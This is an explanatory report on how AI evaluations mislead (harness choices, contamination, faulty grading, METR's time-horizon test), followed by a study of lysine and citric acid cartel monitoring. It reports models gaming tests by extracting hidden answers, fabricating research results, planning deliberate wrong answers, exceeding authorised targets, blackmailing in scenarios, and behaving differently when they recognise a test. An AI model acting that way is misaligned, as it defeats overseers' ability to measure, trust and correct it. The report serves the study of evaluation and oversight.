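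The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. The models could also spend different amounts of effort on reasoning before they acted:

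| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Nearly all of the difference between the two headline scores comes from the harness. The scores come from different effort settings, but at high effort in both harnesses, the gap is 45 points. The 99.9 percent is also the best of six results in the Provider Adapter harness, which average 98.3 percent, so picking the best added only 1.6 points.

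OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9 percent. Many people then compared it with the 7.8 percent scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, though the lower score came from the Standard harness. The technology site TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage made this comparison without a warning.

OpenAI had argued weeks earlier that the generic harness was the misleading one. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.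 OpenAI's own products use both settings, so the higher score is probably closer to what its customers get.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare companies, and says a future artificial general intelligence should cope with it. Both positions are reasonable, because the harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, and the other shows what a model can do with software its developer built for it. Taking one measurement for the other is a failure of validity, and there is also a failure of completeness when a developer has both scores and publishes only the more flattering one.

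A fixed common harness stops developers from choosing a set-up that favours their model, but it can understate what the model can do. This is a serious drawback when testing for dangerous abilities, because an attacker would use whichever software worked best. ARC Prize now plans to report both scores with clear labels. Reporting both works for a benchmark with two harnesses, but developers can build many more.

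### Questions the model has seen, and answers the grader gets wrong

Models can also score well because they trained on the questions. This can happen on the Arena even though visitors write new prompts every day, because some prompts recur. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3 percent of the prompts Cohere received from the Arena in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. A developer that runs its own model for the Arena receives every prompt visitors send to that model.

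To estimate how much Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, with Arena material making up 0, 30 or 70 percent of the training examples. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site, the copies beat one of Meta's models 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent of the time, respectively. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent, so the Arena data had raised their win rate on Arena prompts without making them more knowledgeable.

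The operators replied that an AI model had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment doesn't show that human voters would have preferred them. Singh and colleagues say that ArenaHard's rankings normally match the Arena's closely. That may not hold, however, for models trained on this material. The experiment is good evidence that exposure to the material helps, but weaker evidence of how much it helps on the Arena itself.

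Coding benchmarks have had the same trouble, along with faulty grading. In 2026, OpenAI audited two of them, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI found in the Verified audit that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that rejected correct solutions.

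That share doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems on which models did badly. But it still amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, enough to lower a capable model's score by up to 16 percentage points. Prior exposure makes a test less valid because the test then partly measures memory, while faulty grading makes the result inaccurate. A model that has memorised the expected solution can even score higher than a more able model whose solution is correct but different.

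The usual way to prevent test questions from being exposed is to have someone other than the developer keep them secret. But outsiders then can't inspect the questions or the answer key, which makes faulty grading harder to find. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on private evaluators, organisations that hide some or all of their testing process. Readers have to trust that these evaluators are competent and, if developers are also their customers, independent.

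Secret questions don't stay secret for long either, because an evaluator testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers has to send the questions there, and the developer could keep a copy. The evaluator could use each set once and then publish it so that outsiders could check the grading, but it would need new questions of equal difficulty for every model.

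## GPT-5.6 Sol: one test of autonomous ability, three results

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, keeps most of its test tasks private and scores the results itself, so developers can't choose the tasks or the scoring. In June 2026 it published the results of a pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The same runs gave three different results, depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model had cheated, and the highest was more than twenty times the lowest.

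The test measures how difficult a technical job a model can finish without human help. This ability matters to customers who want to delegate work to a model, and to anyone worried that a model could run a cyberattack alone or speed up the development of its successors.

### From passes and fails to hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled human needs. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, since models that succeed usually finish several times faster than people.

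METR starts by timing people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For tasks without reliable times it uses estimates. The model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

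P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half. The formula has the same form as the Chatbot Arena formula, with a task in place of the opponent.

In a March technical note, METR (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and the note's other figures imply a β of roughly 0.6. With those values, the curve predicts that the model passes 82 percent of one-hour tasks and 40 percent of 24-hour tasks. Because the curve is shallow, a small change in the pass rate changes the horizon a lot. If Opus 4.6 passed 60 percent of 12-hour tasks instead of 50, with the same β, its horizon would be almost 24 hours.

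Passing more tasks can even lower a model's time horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on short tasks flatten the curve of success rate against task length, so the curve reaches 50 percent at a longer task length.

METR also has little data on long tasks. The suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, METR had timed humans on only five when it released the current suite in January 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the margin of error for Opus 4.6's estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly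 shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

Even an accurate horizon applies only to self-contained, easily scored tasks like those in the suite. In its note on the measure's limits, METR reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Messy work also seems to be harder for models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46 percent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from similar data that METR's chart greatly overstates what models can do in real workplaces. Comparing OpenAI's figures with METR's horizons is rough, because OpenAI estimates both the task lengths and the success rates itself, but the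 gap is large enough to take seriously.

METR has been trying to close it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update METR published in November 2026, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

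### Three ways to mark a cheat

GPT-5.6 Sol took the older suite, and METR caught it cheating more often than any public model it had run in its usual harness. In its summary of the evaluation, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR then calculated the horizon in three ways:

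| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none stated |

METR doesn't consider any of the three results a robust measurement. The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work, and the third estimate is at least nine times as long as the longest task in the suite.

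The standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, seems fair because a model that steals the answer hasn't done the task. But the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, in which case the rule understates its ability. Discarding the attempts avoids guessing whether it could have, but left METR with no attempts at several of the long tasks, where the evidence matters most. Counting cheating as success credits the model with software skills it never showed, though someone worried about hacking might reply that breaking into the marking system is itself a worrying skill.

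A developer free to choose the scoring rule after seeing the results could publish any of the three results without saying anything false. It could tell customers that the horizon was "over 270 hours, counting every attempt that passed the automatic checks" and tell a regulator that it was "11.3 hours, with rule-breaking attempts marked as failures". The two figures differ by a factor of about 24. Horizons have doubled about every seven months on average since 2019, so that difference equals more than two and a half years of progress.

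METR already had a standard rule and published all three figures, so it couldn't be accused of picking a convenient one. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the standard figure puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Setting the rule in advance prevents a tester from choosing the figure it prefers, but doesn't ensure that the figure is accurate.

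The result also depends on how carefully the tester looks for cheating, because an undetected cheat counts as a success under all three rules. METR uses software to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. For Sol, it also had the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A developer that searched less carefully would report a longer horizon, even if it followed METR's standard rule exactly.

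Although its own test failed, METR still reached a conclusion about Sol's danger. It judged that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research. METR based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so it relied partly on the developer's self-reports.

OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says they checked it only for confidential information and didn't change the post's conclusions. But it adds that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR doesn't take money from the big developers, though it does accept free computing credits, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* The two organisations agree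 that the model cheated. R&D World quotes OpenAI's system card as acknowledging "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

### How a test misses an ability

Sol's cheating made its ability hard to measure, since the result could be too high or too low. Most other weaknesses in a test of dangerous ability lower the result, and this can happen without anyone intending it.

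Weak elicitation is probably the most common reason a test understates a model's ability. Before METR scores a new model, it tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a harness and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the main set and checks whether the model ran out of tokens. The process takes at least one to two weeks. A tester with three days left before a launch could skip any of these steps, which would tend to lower the score. The effect can be large, since two harness settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. An outsider who sees only the low score can't tell whether the tester was dishonest, rushed or unskilled.

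The tester may also have an earlier or weaker version of the model. OpenAI gave METR the final version of Sol and a "railfree" one, presumably with fewer safeguards, which is good practice. By contrast, METR's chart labels its entry for Claude Mythos Preview "early". Tests of released models can also understate what a developer has in its own offices. When METR investigated Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, it found three internal models that were better than any the public had seen, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

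Even when the measurement is sound, a threshold can be loose enough that the tester decides whether the model has crossed it. Anthropic promised extra security and monitoring by the time its AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said that it didn't believe its models had reached that point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. It found that since October 2025, Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

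An estimate of 1.9 is close enough to the threshold of 2 that a developer could defend saying it had crossed it or that it hadn't. The answer also depends on whether the whole speed-up counts or only the part caused by AI. METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up, which would put AI's contribution nearer 1.7. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's August statement may still have been right at the time, since the pace was rising. Readers can't determine who is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions and quotes Anthropic's reason, that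 the details could help other developers move faster.

### What zero successes rule out

Too few attempts can hide an ability as well, and here it is possible to work out how much. Take the developer whose model solved 0 of 20 dangerous tasks. Suppose that the model has the same chance p of succeeding at every attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails all n attempts is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest success rate compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence, set that chance equal to 5 percent and solve for p:

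p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With n = 20, the limit is 14 percent. A model that succeeds about one time in seven would still fail all 20 attempts in about one such test out of twenty. With 60 attempts, the limit falls to 5 percent. The limit is approximately 3/n, so a tester needs about 300 failures in a row to bring it down to 1 percent, and about 3,000 for 0.1 percent.

A model with a 5 percent success rate would fail twenty attempts in a row 36 percent of the time. But a user can try more often than the tester did. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 percent, and the expected number of successes is five. A tester would need about 5,800 attempts without a success to show with 95 percent confidence that a user with 100 attempts has at most a 5 percent chance of succeeding even once.

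Whether repeated attempts help an attacker depends on the task. Someone trying to break into a computer system can often see immediately whether an attempt worked, and can try again for a few dollars. But someone following a faulty laboratory protocol may lose weeks on each failure and never find out which step was wrong. Twenty failures are therefore more reassuring for the laboratory task, even though the arithmetic is the same.

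The assumption of a constant success rate is also doubtful. METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its time horizon. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model's 5 percent average comes from reliable success at one task in twenty, 100 attempts at any of the other nineteen won't help. But an attacker who can choose among targets needs only one on which the model succeeds, and a test with twenty tasks could easily have missed it.

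The same calculation applies to claims about a model's behaviour. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and OpenAI reported 0 percent for Astra. The improvement is surely real if the test had at least a few dozen runs, but how much risk could remain depends on the exact number of runs. Zero in 60 runs would be consistent with a true rate of 5 percent, which would mean many incidents across millions of uses.

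### When the model recognises the test

These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) show why this assumption matters, using the example of a company that runs a coding model on 1,000 tests and releases it only if it never writes insecure code. Before the tests, the company thinks the model is equally likely to be sound or to have a hidden tendency to sabotage. If a sabotaging model wrote insecure code 1 percent of the time, both in tests and in use, it would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Passing them all would then be very strong evidence that the model is sound.

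Now suppose that a sabotaging model can tell a test from real use and writes secure code only in tests. Both kinds of model then pass every time, so the odds remain 50:50 after 1,000 tests or any larger number.

Models can already recognise some tests. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet during a biology test whose instructions said that a high score would prevent its release. The model planned some wrong answers, then guessed that the situation was a test of its honesty and gave the right ones. In blackmail experiments that Anthropic published in June 2025, researchers had Claude Opus 4 state whether it thought the scenario was real. The model blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs where it classified the scenario as real and in 6.5 percent of those where it classified the scenario as a test. This difference is what one would expect if recognising the test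 changed the model's behaviour, but it doesn't prove that it did.

Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. OpenAI's November 2026 system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it showed that OpenAI's monitoring could catch such behaviour. METR says it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

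Seth and Sankarapu (2026) generalise this problem in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. Laws and policies increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, won't escape its operators' control and has only limited potential for catastrophe. Most of the available evidence comes from observing what models do. But a model that hides an objective throughout a test leaves the same record as one with no such objective, so testers can't use the record to tell them apart. Better elicitation doesn't solve this, because testers still see only behaviour.

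Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to look inside the model as well. They cite work in which simple statistical detectors applied to a model's internal activity caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Even then, if one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, the detector would flag about 100 honest answers for each deceptive one it caught. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators rarely have. Seth and Sankarapu concede that research on models' internals isn't yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

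Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a capability. If a model breaks into a well-protected network under fair conditions, it can do so, whatever it does in other tests. Each genuine success sets a lower bound on ability, and better elicitation or more attempts can only raise that bound. Only genuine successes count, so Sol's 270 hours isn't a lower bound on its skill at software.

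Tests can also limit sabotage if a model can't tell them from real use. In Kovařík and colleagues' example, a model that behaved the same way in both would be more likely to fail the tests if it wrote insecure code more often. To get as much insecure code as possible into use, it would do best to write some about once in 1,000 tasks. It would then pass all the tests 37 percent of the time and produce about ten insecure programs in 10,000 uses. That isn't safe, but the tests would have kept the sabotage rare. Making tests realistic enough is hard, and a developer can't show it has done so just by reporting that the model never mentioned being tested.

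Tests can supply good evidence that a model is able to do a dangerous task, so a voluntary agreement can use them to decide when safeguards are required. But if the agreement also lets a developer skip safeguards because its model failed, the tests must establish an upper bound on the model's ability, and the developer that wants to skip the safeguards is usually the one that decided how much effort to put into getting the model to succeed.

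## The lysine and citric acid cartels: policing an agreement with self-reported sales

Companies that sign a voluntary agreement with competitors need to know whether the others are keeping it, and often the only evidence is what the others report. Price-fixing cartels have the same problem. No court will enforce their illegal agreements, so members have to police one another, and in many industries they can't see what their rivals charge or how much they sell.

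Two cartels of the early 1990s tried to solve this by having every member report its own sales each month. One controlled lysine, an amino acid that feed makers add to food for pigs and poultry, and the other citric acid, which gives soft drinks their sharp taste. Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), an American grain processor, belonged to both, and one of its executives began working with the FBI in November 1992. FBI raids in June 1995 ended both cartels. The record is unusually full because several members later gave investigators minutes, sales tables and accounts of the meetings.

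### Quotas, monthly reports and compulsory purchases

ADM entered the lysine market in 1991 with a plant that roughly doubled the world's capacity, and by the summer of 1992 the price had fallen by about half. That June, ADM met the Japanese producers Ajinomoto and Kyowa in Mexico and agreed to raise prices. Two Korean producers, Sewon and Cheil, joined in August. According to the European Commission's ruling, *Commission Decision of 7 June 2000* (2001), the five companies fixed prices but couldn't agree on how much each would sell. Prices rose in some regions, but members accused one another of undercutting, and by early 1993 prices were low again. The producers blamed this partly on the lack of sales quotas.

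They settled on quotas for 1994: 84,000 tons for Ajinomoto, 67,000 for ADM, 46,000 for Kyowa, at least 34,000 for Sewon and 17,000 for Cheil. Each company would report its sales to Ajinomoto within 15 days of the end of every month. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes how an Ajinomoto employee turned the reports into a "scorecard" for the group. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from companies that had sold less. If Sewon sold 1,000 tons over its quota, for instance, it would have to buy 1,000 tons from its rivals, so they would lose little from its extra sales.

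The citric acid cartel had such a system from its first meeting, in Basel in March 1991. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5 December 2001* (2002) sets out the quotas. The members based them on their average sales over the previous three years and soon expressed them as shares of their combined sales. Haarmann & Reimer got 32 percent, ADM 26.3, Jungbunzlauer 23 and Hoffmann-La Roche 13.7. The remaining 5 percent went to Cerestar, which joined in 1992. By the seventh of each month, the companies reported their sales to the secretary of the Hoffmann-La Roche executive who chaired the cartel, and she or a colleague phoned back with everyone's figures.

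By the end of 1991, Haarmann & Reimer was well above its quota and ADM was below its own by a similar amount, so Haarmann & Reimer had to buy about 7,000 tons from ADM. It was reluctant, but the chairman told it that the cartel couldn't survive without trust on this point, and by ADM's count it bought almost 7,200 tons between 1992 and 1995. In another compensating purchase, Jungbunzlauer rejected most of a 900-ton consignment from Cerestar, saying the quality was too low.

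### Who checked the reports

Harrington and Skrzypacz write that independent Swiss auditors checked the citric acid cartel's sales reports, but the European Commission found that the figures the members gave one another "were never audited independently". The auditors checked a separate set of figures, which the same companies sent to their trade association. The association made these figures anonymous before the audit and published the total afterwards. Members could add up the figures they had given one another and compare the sum with the audited total.

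The Commission thought that this comparison could identify a company that gave false data. But a mismatched total shows only that somebody lied, and a company that gave the cartel and the association the same false figures might have escaped notice. Even so, a member that wanted to hide sales had to deceive both.

ADM recommended the Swiss system to the lysine producers in May 1993. Sewon soon wanted an audit too, because the lysine quotas depended on past sales and a company could gain by overstating its 1992 sales as well as by understating its current ones. Sewon said it would accept 34,000 tons only if accountants confirmed Ajinomoto's and Kyowa's figures for 1992. It wanted one firm to examine every company, while the Japanese companies wanted to use their own accountants. The European Commission traces this dispute through several meetings in the spring of 1994 and records no agreement.

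According to Harrington and Skrzypacz, though, the cartel did have auditors, and Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons from them. That was about 4 percent of Ajinomoto's 1994 quota, and Ajinomoto also collected the other members' reports. An internal memo called for hiding 1,000 tons in its Thai business. Some auditing may have gone ahead despite the dispute, or Ajinomoto may have been preparing for an audit that never happened.

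Cheil told the Commission that it had given the others misleading sales figures and had never intended to keep to its quota. This admission supported Cheil's argument that it had not really joined the agreement on quantities. Despite the misleading figures, the members' shares of the world market at the end of 1994 were almost identical to the shares they had allotted one another.

### Secret price cuts and false alarms

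The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that a cartel's central problem is the secret price cut. A member that quietly offers a large customer a discount wins extra sales at close to the cartel price while the others keep to the agreement. Its rivals don't see the discount, only that they have lost customers, which also happens by chance. Stigler concluded that collusion is easiest where prices become known anyway, as when a government opens sealed bids in public.

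Edward Green and Robert Porter formally modeled the problem in 1984. In their model, firms secretly choose how much to produce, and everyone then sees the market price, which depends on total output and random swings in demand. Economists call this public monitoring because all parties see the same noisy evidence. A low price may mean a firm overproduced, or only that demand was weak. The firms restrict output until the price drops below an agreed level, then compete for a while before cooperating again.

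If this rule works, no firm ever cheats, so every price war starts without any cheating. The firms know this but must start the price war anyway, because a firm that expected no price war after a low price would have a reason to overproduce. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *Cartel bargaining and monitoring*, contrast this with a 1971 model by James Friedman in which rivals see any cheating immediately. In that model, the threat of a price war is enough to deter cheating, so no price war takes place.

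A simple condition shows how much false alarms matter. Suppose each party to an agreement gains v in every period that cooperation lasts, and can gain g once by breaching. The others punish a breach with probability d. They punish a party when nobody has breached (a false alarm) with probability f. Punishment ends cooperation permanently. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a party values the next period relative to this one.

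Cooperation is worth v now and, unless a false alarm ends it, the same stream of gains again from the next period. Its value W is therefore v + δ(1 − f)W, which gives

W = v / (1 − δ(1 − f)).

A breach raises the chance of losing W from f to d, so a party has no reason to breach if

g ≤ δ(d − f)W.

If g = 10, v = 2 and δ = 0.9, a breach brings in five periods' worth of gains at once. The chance of punishment needed to deter it rises quickly with the chance of a false alarm:

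| Chance of a false alarm, f | Value of cooperation, W | Chance of punishment needed, d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0.56 |
| 0.02 | 16.9 | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 13.8 | 0.86 |
| 0.07 | 12.3 | 0.98 |
| 0.08 | 11.6 | more than 1, so impossible |

False alarms weaken deterrence in two ways. They shorten the agreement's expected life, so a cheat has less to lose, and they reduce the benefit of honesty, because an honest party may be punished too. The first effect is larger here. When f rises from 0 to 0.05, the fall in W alone raises the required d from 0.56 to 0.81, and the second effect raises it further to 0.86.

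The parties can't fix this just by becoming stricter or more lenient. If they punish only on overwhelming evidence, so that d is 0.6 and f is 0.01, a party that breaches loses 9.7 in expected future gains, less than the 10 it gets from the breach. If they punish on slight suspicion, with d at 0.95 and f at 0.1, it loses only 8.1. A rule in between, with d at 0.85 and f at 0.03, would raise the loss to 11.6 and deter the breach, but such a rule exists only if the evidence is good enough.

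Levenstein and Suslow think this is why cartels collect so much information about their members, and that cartels would rather invest in better evidence than go through price wars. They also describe a theoretical result in which frequent information helps a member cheat, because the member can see how its cheating shows up in the market and adjust it to avoid suspicion. Nevertheless, they found that sharing information played an important part in monitoring in the 41 international cartels they studied, all of which the European Commission had fined.

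### A price on every reported sale

Monthly sales reports would be excellent evidence if they were true. But a member that has secretly cut its price and sold more than its quota has a motive to leave out the extra sales, especially if reporting them means it has to buy a rival's product. Harrington and Skrzypacz worked out conditions under which it would report them anyway.

In the model, each of n firms sets a price that the others don't see and then learns only its own sales. This is private monitoring, since no two firms have the same evidence. Total demand varies by chance and nobody observes it. The firms then report their sales simultaneously. Each firm pays an amount z for every unit it reported, and the others share the money equally. A lottery then decides whether the cartel continues, with odds that depend on the sum of the reports. If the cartel breaks down, or if any firm fails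 to report or pay, the firms compete from then on.

The payments remove the motive to undercut. When a firm takes a sale from a rival, it pays z and also misses out on z/(n − 1), its share of what the rival would have paid. Together these come to nz/(n − 1). The firm therefore chooses its price as though its marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, were

c + nz/(n − 1),

where c is the true cost of production.

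Suppose three firms can each make a unit for $5, and competition leads them to charge $1 above their cost. Without a cartel, the price is $6. If z is $1, each sale costs a firm an extra $1.50, so its effective cost is $6.50 and it charges $7.50. Nobody has to inspect prices, because each firm prefers to charge $7.50 once it takes the payments into account. The payments stay within the group and cancel out on average, so the firms keep the extra $1.50 a unit.

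Charging firms for every sale works much like charging them for exceeding a quota, which is what real cartels did. A firm that sells q units in a market of m units pays zq and receives z(m − q)/(n − 1). Its net payment is nz/(n − 1) times q − m/n, the amount by which it has exceeded an equal share of the market. A firm below an equal share receives money on balance. The compulsory purchases had much the same effect, because a company that buys from a rival at a price above the rival's cost gives that rival a profit. Harrington and Skrzypacz concede that they have no records of what the companies paid for these purchases.

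The idea is much older than the lysine cartel. Under the International Steel Agreement of 1926, which divided production among Germany, France, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Saar, a country paid $4 into a common fund for each ton above its quota and received $2 for each ton below.

### A lottery that punishes low totals

As described so far, the scheme works only if the reports are honest, and a firm saves z for each unit it leaves out. The lottery discourages firms from hiding sales without anyone having to find out who lied, or even whether anyone did. Let M be the most that the market could ever demand. If the reports add up to M, the cartel is certain to continue. For each unit they fall short, the chance of breakdown rises by a fixed amount k. In the example, a firm that hides one sale saves $1 but makes the cartel slightly more likely to end.

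A firm might instead report sales it never made to keep the cartel from breaking down. It would have to pay z for each one and would risk pushing the reported total above M. The total can't exceed M if everyone is honest, so the model includes an extra chance of breakdown when it does.

Suppose that total demand in the three-firm example is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 100 units. Each firm sells 30 units on average, so the cartel is worth 30 × $1.50 = $45 a period to each firm. Suppose also that the discount factor is again 0.9 and that each missing unit adds 0.32 percentage points to the chance of breakdown. The chance is then zero when reported sales total 100, 6.4 percent when they total 80, and 3.2 percent on average, which is the false-alarm rate f. Using the formula for W above, the cartel is worth about $350 to each firm. Hiding one unit costs a firm 0.9 × 0.0032 × $350,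 or about $1, which is what it saves. If the chance of breakdown rose slightly faster with each missing unit, the firm would lose by lying.

It might seem that a cartel could always keep its members honest by making k large enough. But honest firms face the lottery as well. If average demand is μ, honest reports fall short of M by M − μ units on average, so f = k(M − μ). The expected cost of hiding one unit is then

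δkW = δkv / (1 − δ + δk(M − μ)).

As k grows, this approaches but never reaches v/(M − μ), because a harsher lottery also ends the cartel sooner. Honest reporting is therefore possible only if v/(M − μ) is greater than z.

When the price that firms settle on is always their cost plus a constant, as in the example, v is easy to calculate. The price rises by nz/(n − 1) and each firm sells μ/n units on average, so v = zμ/(n − 1). The payment z then drops out of the condition, which becomes

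μ/(M − μ) > n − 1.

If this holds and the firms are patient enough, a cartel can sustain honest reports. With three firms, the ratio must exceed 2. If demand is spread evenly between 80 and 100, μ is 90 and the ratio is 90/10 = 9, so the condition holds. If demand is spread evenly between 20 and 100, μ is 60 and the ratio is 60/40 = 1.5, so the condition fails. Low totals are then so common even when firms report honestly that punishing low totals would end the cartel too often.

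If demand is spread evenly over a range, the condition is that the highest demand must be less than n/(n − 2) times the lowest. That factor is 3 for three firms, 2 for four and about 1.67 for five, so larger groups need steadier demand. Harrington and Skrzypacz think that most markets where cartels form would meet this condition. Only unexpected changes in demand count in the model, since firms can allow for growth or a recession they foresee. Demand for basic commodities probably has few large surprises.

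### Why honest reporting still destroys value

Every firm in this equilibrium tells the truth, yet the cartel can still collapse. It breaks down after a month of weak demand and an unlucky draw in the lottery, even though every firm knows that none has cheated. As in Green and Porter's model, the firms can't agree to overlook a low total, because the next firm to hide a sale would expect them to overlook it again.

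In the example, a cartel with no risk of breakdown would be worth $45/(1 − 0.9) = $450 to each firm. The risk reduces this to $350, so the firms lose 22 percent of their gains to keep their reports honest. More patient firms can use a lottery with a lower chance of breakdown, but they also care more about the distant profits that a breakdown would destroy. These effects cancel out, so the loss stays at 22 percent. In general, the share lost is at least (n − 1)(M − μ)/μ. With demand spread evenly between 20 and 100, this minimum would be 133 percent, more than the cartel's entire gains, which also shows why the scheme fails there.

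Better information about the total would avoid the loss. If all the firms knew exactly how much the market had bought, a shortfall in the reports would prove that someone had lied. They could threaten to end the cartel only if the reports fell short, and patient firms would never have to carry out the threat. The audited totals of the citric acid producers' trade association came fairly close to this, because they gave the members something other than their own word to check the reports against. Harrington and Skrzypacz also construct a two-firm example in which total sales can never fall below a known minimum. Punishing the firms only when their reports add up to less than that minimum keeps them honest without any loss.

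They suspect, but have not proved in general, that any scheme of this kind has to punish low totals somehow. They also think a cartel needs payments based on the reports to stop undercutting, although later models of collusion work without payments.

### How well the model fits the two cartels

Harrington and Skrzypacz call the firms' behaviour in their model the "lysine strategy", and much of it matches what the companies did. The members reported their sales, compared them with quotas and compensated one another for differences. The European Commission later compared members' reported sales with their real sales in at least one other cartel, in carbonless paper, and found the reports accurate.

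The lottery, which keeps reports honest in the model, has much weaker support. Harrington and Skrzypacz acknowledge that there is little evidence that cartel members discussed when they would give up. They reasonably assume that everyone understood that implausible reports or missed payments could bring the cartel down. ADM did threaten a new price war in August 1994, but it was responding to Sewon's open demand for a much larger quota, not to a suspiciously low total for reported sales.

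The model also doesn't explain why Ajinomoto and Cheil apparently hid sales, since firms in the model never do. Perhaps the lysine cartel's punishments were too uncertain to satisfy the condition for honest reporting, or the two companies misjudged the risk. Harrington and Skrzypacz describe the underreporting as isolated and the cartel as largely successful, and the 1994 market shares support that description.

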